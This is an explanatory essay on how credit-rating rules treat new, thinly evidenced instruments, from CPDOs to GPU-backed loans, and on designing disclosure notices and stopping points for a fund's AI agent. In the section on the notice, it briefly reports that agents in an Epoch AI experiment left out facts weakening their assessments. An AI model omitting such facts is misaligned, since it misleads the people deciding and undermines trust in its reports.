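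The European Union turned similar ideas into law. Under the text published by EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database, a rating agency must say "in a prominent place" if historical data are limited. If thin data or the complexity of a new kind of instrument raises serious doubt about whether a rating can be credible, the agency "shall refrain from issuing a credit rating or withdraw an existing rating". An earlier part of the same annex requires a review team independent of the rating business to check whether existing models suit new instruments (*Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2009).

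The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the agencies, can fine those that break these rules. The basic fine is €500,000 to €750,000 for rating something the agency should have refused, and €90,000 to €200,000 for leaving out the warning about limited data. Aggravating factors increase the fine, which would reach €2.25 million if a large agency deliberately rated such an instrument, kept the rating for more than six months and harmed the quality of its ratings. The fine must at least equal the agency's gain from the breach, up to a limit of 20% of its annual turnover. A fine equal to the gain removes the expected profit only if the agency is certain to be caught. With a 50% chance of escaping, an agency that made €5 million from a new product would expect to pay €2.5 million.

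In the United States, the SEC requires rating agencies to include a standard form with most ratings. Under eCFR's *Disclosure requirements*, the form covers any limits on the historical data, the assumed correlation of defaults in structured products, and the five assumptions that would change the rating most if they were wrong. The agency has to show the effect of each assumption with specific examples. The form does not oblige the agency to refuse to rate an instrument.

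| Subject | IOSCO code | EU regulation | SEC rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| New type of debt | Senior managers review whether the agency can rate it | An independent team reviews whether the models suit it | The agency must consider controls for reviewing and approving new methods |
| Little history | Disclose it and its effect on the rating | State it prominently | Describe the limits in the form |
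| Serious doubt about a credible rating | Do not rate | Do not rate, or withdraw the rating | No duty to refuse |
| Sensitivity to assumptions | Disclose how far the agency analyzes it | Explain it, with best-case and worst-case ratings | Five assumptions, with examples |
| Marking structured ratings | Preferably a different identifier | An additional symbol | Each symbol must have a consistent meaning for all types of debt |
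| Force | Voluntary | Binding, with fines | Binding on registered agencies |

The SEC's rule on symbols (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) is compatible with the European one, because an agency can keep the same letters and add a mark. Agencies write "(sf)", for structured finance, after the grade. An investor in 2006 would have known from this mark that a mortgage pool's AAA was a different kind of AAA from a company's. But a pool of 30-year fixed-rate loans and an ABS CDO would both have carried it, so it would not have shown which rating was based on less evidence.

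### Applying the rules to the old instruments

The SEC's form would have been most useful for the CPDO. S&P would have had to list the assumptions that mattered most, and Jagot's judgment shows which those were. An investor could have read that the note would lose its AAA rating if low spreads lasted two years instead of one, and would fall below investment grade without the roll-down benefit. Few buyers who saw that on the form could have mistaken the note for an ordinary AAA bond. But the rule exempts issuers outside the United States whose securities are sold only abroad, and the notes that Australian councils bought may well have been exempt.

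The form is less suited to an ABS CDO because it treats assumptions one at a time. If an agency using the one-factor model from the CDO discussion assumes that each bond has a 0.5% chance of default and that the correlation is 0.3, the senior tranche has about a 0.01% chance of failing. Raising only the correlation to 0.5 increases that chance to 0.17%, and raising only the default probability to 5% increases it to 2.7%. Raising both increases it to 5.3%, almost twice what the two separate results suggest. The rule also doesn't specify how wrong each assumption should be in the agency's examples, so an agency could choose small errors.

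A duty to refuse fits the ABS CDO better. By one account, S&P's modelers had too few defaults to estimate the correlation, which is a clear case of missing data. Under the EU's rule, the agency would have had to explain why it could rate the security anyway.

The CPDO is a harder case for the refusal rule. The data S&P needed were public and reliable, but nobody at the agency had calculated the volatility. S&P believed the figure it had, so in 2006 it could have argued that it had no serious doubts about the quality of its information. Only an independent reviewer who recalculated the number would have found the error, so the refusal rule depends on the review rule.

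EU law also governs how agencies handle errors like the programming mistake Moody's found in its CPDO model. An agency that discovers an error must now tell ESMA and the affected issuers immediately. If the error affects ratings, the agency must publish it on its website, review those ratings within six months, and place them under observation in the meantime.

### Do the rules work?

The agencies adopted the voluntary code quickly, at least in their written policies. According to IOSCO's *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies* (2014), a 2009 review found that Moody's, S&P and Fitch had substantially implemented it, including the 2008 changes, while most other agencies still followed the 2004 version. Smaller agencies have since written similar duties into their own codes. CI Ratings, for example, promises to state the limits of a rating prominently when there is little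 historical data, as with "an innovative financial vehicle".

Adopting a code is weak evidence of a change in behavior, as S&P's 2004 code showed. Enforcement cases are better evidence that the rules have some force. In 2015, S&P settled with the SEC over commercial mortgage securities it had rated using a different calculation from the one it had described to investors, and agreed not to rate that type of deal for a year. In 2017, ESMA fined two Moody's companies a total of €1.24 million over how they announced ratings and disclosed their rating methods.

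Both cases concerned what an agency had told investors about its method. It is much harder to prove that an agency should have refused to rate. The supervisor would have to show that the agency's doubts were, or should have been, serious, and the agency would reply that its analysts had studied the question and were satisfied. EU law also bars the supervisor from interfering with the content of ratings and methods. A supervisor can more easily check whether the independent review took place, who carried it out, and what it found.

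The EU's warning can also end up where few people will read it. If the required disclosures would be too long for the report, the agency may put them elsewhere and link to them prominently. That is reasonable for a list of data sources, but it is a poor way to tell investors that nobody has seen this kind of security go through a recession.

Investors' response to such warnings is hard to measure because every rating of the same kind comes with the same form, so there are no unwarned investors to compare with. Mortgage bonds that went into CDOs paid extra interest, which suggests that some investors looked beyond the letter ratings before the crisis, but many buyers of AAA securities did not.

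A researcher could make some progress with two comparisons. First, they could match new AAA securities by maturity and size, and check whether those with a limited-history warning pay higher interest. Second, they could use the lists that an EU rule requires agencies to publish of every deal submitted to them for initial review, whether or not the issuer later hires them. Comparing those lists with the ratings that followed would show how often an agency reviewed a deal but did not go on to rate it. The researcher would also have to ask the issuers why, since the comparison would not show whether the agency had refused or the issuer had chosen a more generous rival.

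### Ratings for data centers and computer chips

Debt that pays for data centers and the specialized chips (GPUs) inside them is a current test of these rules. The tracker described in EconoTimes' *S&P Global Ratings Dashboard Tracks $105.3 Billion in Data Center Debt Issuance* listed 32 rated North American deals in October 2026, and asset-backed securities made up 26.4% of the total, or about $28 billion. MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026), a repost of a Forbes article, puts this year's junk bonds for US data centers at $37 billion, more than four times the total for 2025.

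Some of this debt is less novel than it looks, because a data center is a building with tenants and agencies have rated securities backed by rents for decades. Loans that depend on the chips have a much shorter record. *AI Credit*, a report by the smaller American agency KBRA, warns that such financing "is not a single credit category", because the risk depends mainly on who repays the debt and under what contract.

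The agencies have been writing their methods for data center securities while the market grows. The law firm Linklaters (2026) lists new or revised methods from Moody's in February 2025, Morningstar DBRS (the successor to DBRS) in April and Fitch in September. KBRA took comments on its proposed method until January 3, 2026, and released the final version six days later (KBRA, 2026). Until then, it had rated these deals with its general method for asset-backed securities and its methods for commercial property.

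Using an older method for a while is not necessarily a mistake, and methods for commercial property fit a data center much better than corporate correlations fitted mortgage bonds. KBRA also asked for public comments, which no agency did for the ABS CDO's correlation. An investor who bought one of the earlier deals would still want to know that the agency had not yet written a method for that kind of deal.

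The agencies disagree about how high the ratings can go. S&P caps them at A+ and Moody's has no cap, according to GlobalCapital's *Moody's unveils data center ratings methodology with no ratings cap*. GlobalCapital's *Triple-A rated co-location ABS data center possible, Fitch says* reports that Fitch would consider AAA for buildings shared by several tenants, partly because the company that collects the rent may advance money to cover shortfalls. DBRS gave AAA to a 2025 deal by Compass Datacenters.

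GlobalCapital's *S&P is right to keep triple-A away from data center ABS* sides with S&P but also presents the case for AAA. Many of the buildings have tenants such as Microsoft, which itself has a AAA rating, and demand for cloud computing seems unlikely to fall soon. However, a tenant's rating shows how likely it is to pay the rent it owes, not whether it will renew the lease. Pooling offers some protection against one tenant leaving, but not every deal is pooled. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* describes a AAA rating for a deal backed by a single redeveloped data center in Illinois.

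A cap makes sense when history is short, because a lower grade needs less evidence. An analyst would need 41 unrelated deals that had all lasted ten years without a default to be 95% confident that the true default rate is below S&P's ten-year limit for BBB, which was 7.1% in the CPDO case. For the AAA limit of 0.728%, the analyst would need 410. Even if all 32 deals in S&P's tracker were unrelated and had already survived ten years, their record would still be consistent with a default rate of almost 9%. Analysts also know things about leases and tenants that this calculation ignores, but they would have to rely on that knowledge much more to justify AAA than BBB.

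Investors can see a cap without opening a disclosure form, because it changes the letter rating, which capital rules and investment limits depend on. But an A+ that reflects missing data looks the same as an A+ that reflects a known risk. An issuer who wants AAA can also hire another agency, much as mortgage issuers did, so S&P's cap protects the meaning of its own ratings more than it protects the market.

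The agencies have been more cautious about loans backed by GPUs. Lambda, which rents out computing power, borrowed $1.0 billion in October 2026 for servers it had already committed to two investment-grade customers. *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Moody's rated the loan Baa1 and DBRS rated it A (low), one step higher. A loan to CoreWeave, a larger competitor whose customers were not investment grade, received junk ratings of Ba2 and BB+. Friedman, in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt*, infers that those customers are AI developers and argues that agencies don't yet have good tools for rating companies with huge commitments and little borrowing history.

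The loans also depend on what happens after the first contracts end. CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan in August that lasts about five years, although its customer contracts average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). KBRA (2026) says the central question is whether customers will still want the chips at an attractive price once the original term is over. Subprime lending similarly depended on refinancing, but here KBRA has stated the assumption publicly.

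Ratings may also matter more to buyers of data center securities if sponsors keep less of the risk. Stan (2026), in *Data centre securitisation*, reported that SEC staff agreed in a letter that these deals fall outside the rule requiring sponsors to keep part of the risk, and that lawyers expect sponsors to hold less equity as a result. The letter has no legal force.

### What the owners of agents have to disclose

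Nothing as specific as the rating rules applies to an agent that assesses a security. System cards seldom cover a particular market, and the OCC's optional framework for banks doesn't apply to funds. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that most developers share little about safety and evaluations.

The EU's AI Act comes closer. It requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that cover their accuracy and the circumstances likely to affect it. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone the rules for these systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes scoring a person's creditworthiness but not assessing a bond, so the fund's agent would fall outside these rules even once they apply.

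Under IOSCO's good practices for asset managers, as summarized by Mondo Visione, managers should judge an instrument's credit quality themselves before they invest, have the expertise to do so, and stay out of some investments. These are recommendations, but they put the responsibility on the fund, which cannot meet it by pointing to the agent's answer or to a AAA rating.

### A notice for one new security

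Suppose a seller offers the fund a $100 million, five-year note that pays 7% interest and is backed by GPU servers. Customer contracts bring in $45 million a year for the first three years, and running the servers costs $10 million a year. The issuer repays the note in five equal annual payments of $24.4 million, including interest.

While the contracts last, the servers earn $35 million a year after costs, which easily covers the payments. After the third payment, the issuer still owes $44 million and has to find customers for servers that are three years old. It then needs revenue of at least $34.4 million a year, so it would miss a payment if rental prices fell by more than about 24%, which would happen if they declined by 9% a year.

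A useful notice would put this in front of the person who decides. The wording and figures below are invented.

| Item | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| What is new | The fund has never bought debt backed by computer chips, and none of the agent's 340 test decisions involved any. Few notes of this kind have outlasted their first customer contracts. |
| What the assessment rests on | The seller's offering document, two credit ratings, and 18 months of rental prices from one broker. Both rating reports draw on the offering document, so treat the three as one source. The agent has not seen the customer contracts. |
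| What the evidence supports | If customers pay as agreed, the issuer will have repaid $56 million of the $100 million by the end of year three. |
| The assumption that would change the answer | The rental price in year four. The issuer can keep paying if the price has fallen by 24% or less. The broker's prices fell by 11% in 18 months, which would mean about 21% over three years. |
| Recommendation | None. The agent cannot tell which side of 24% the price will be on. |
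| Who decides | The credit committee. The order system will reject trades in this note until the committee records a decision. |

The fund should not let the agent write all of this, because it might omit facts that weaken its assessment, as the agents in Epoch AI's experiment did. A program can fill in the first row by comparing the security with the fund's record of tested cases, and a calculator can work out the 24%. The agent can then describe the documents it read and what was missing, with links so an analyst can check the claims.

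The notice names one assumption, whereas the SEC's form requires up to five. A credit committee with ten minutes is more likely to discuss one number than a page of numbers, and in this example the rental price matters far more than anything else. If either of two assumptions could reverse the answer, the notice would need to include both, along with the result if both are wrong.

### Why a general disclaimer does less

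Many AI products display a warning that the system can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The warning is true, and it may help the company in court. EU law similarly requires every credit rating to state that it is the agency's opinion and that investors should rely on it only "to a limited degree".

A warning on every answer can't help a reader tell which answers involve something new. Suppose the fund's agent assesses 1,000 securities a year, and 20 are of a new type. A trader who reads the general disclaimer still knows only that a given security has a 2% chance of being new. Now suppose the fund's program instead attaches a specific notice to 16 of the 20 new securities and, by mistake, to 2% of the 980 familiar ones, or about 20. The trader would see about 36 notices, and 44% of them would be on new securities.

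The advantage disappears if the fund adds notices too freely. If cautious staff widened the rules until 30% of the familiar securities received one, the trader would see about 310 notices, only 5% of them about a new type of security, and the notice would become another disclaimer. The fund should therefore count how many notices lead someone to change or delay a decision, and tighten the rules if few do.

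### When the agent should stop

A notice can accompany an answer or replace it, and the threshold formula from the scoring discussion helps decide which. Suppose the GPU note pays two percentage points a year more than a safe bond. Because the balance shrinks each year, the extra interest comes to about $6 million over the life of the note. If the issuer fails after the third payment and the servers bring in only $14 million of the $44 million still owed, the fund loses $30 million, or about $25 million after subtracting the extra interest already received. Buying makes sense only if the chance of full repayment is above 25/(6 + 25), or about 80%.

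If the evidence is consistent with any probability from 50% to 95%, the agent should make no recommendation, because the answer depends on a number it would have to invent. If an investment-grade customer signs a contract for all five years, the lower end of the range might rise to 90%. The agent could then recommend the note and attach a notice that names the customer as the main risk. The refusal is useful because it shows the seller and the committee which document would settle the question.

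An agent should also stop, even if the numbers look good, when a missing document could reverse its conclusion or when all the evidence comes from the seller. For example, missing customer contracts might let customers leave early. S&P faced something like the second problem when it relied on ABN Amro's figures for the CPDO.

The agent should not make the recommendation or the trade, but it can carry on with work that doesn't depend on the missing evidence. It can calculate the break-even price, list questions for the seller and find the clauses on early termination. This answers part of the complaint about refusals, because an analyst who takes over the case starts with most of the reading done.

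The EU's duty to withdraw a rating also has a counterpart. If the committee buys the note because it expects rental prices to fall by no more than 20%, the notice should stay on file with a trigger, such as a 15% fall before the end of the third year. A program can check the broker's prices each month and send the case back to the committee if they have fallen that far, while the fund may still be able to sell.
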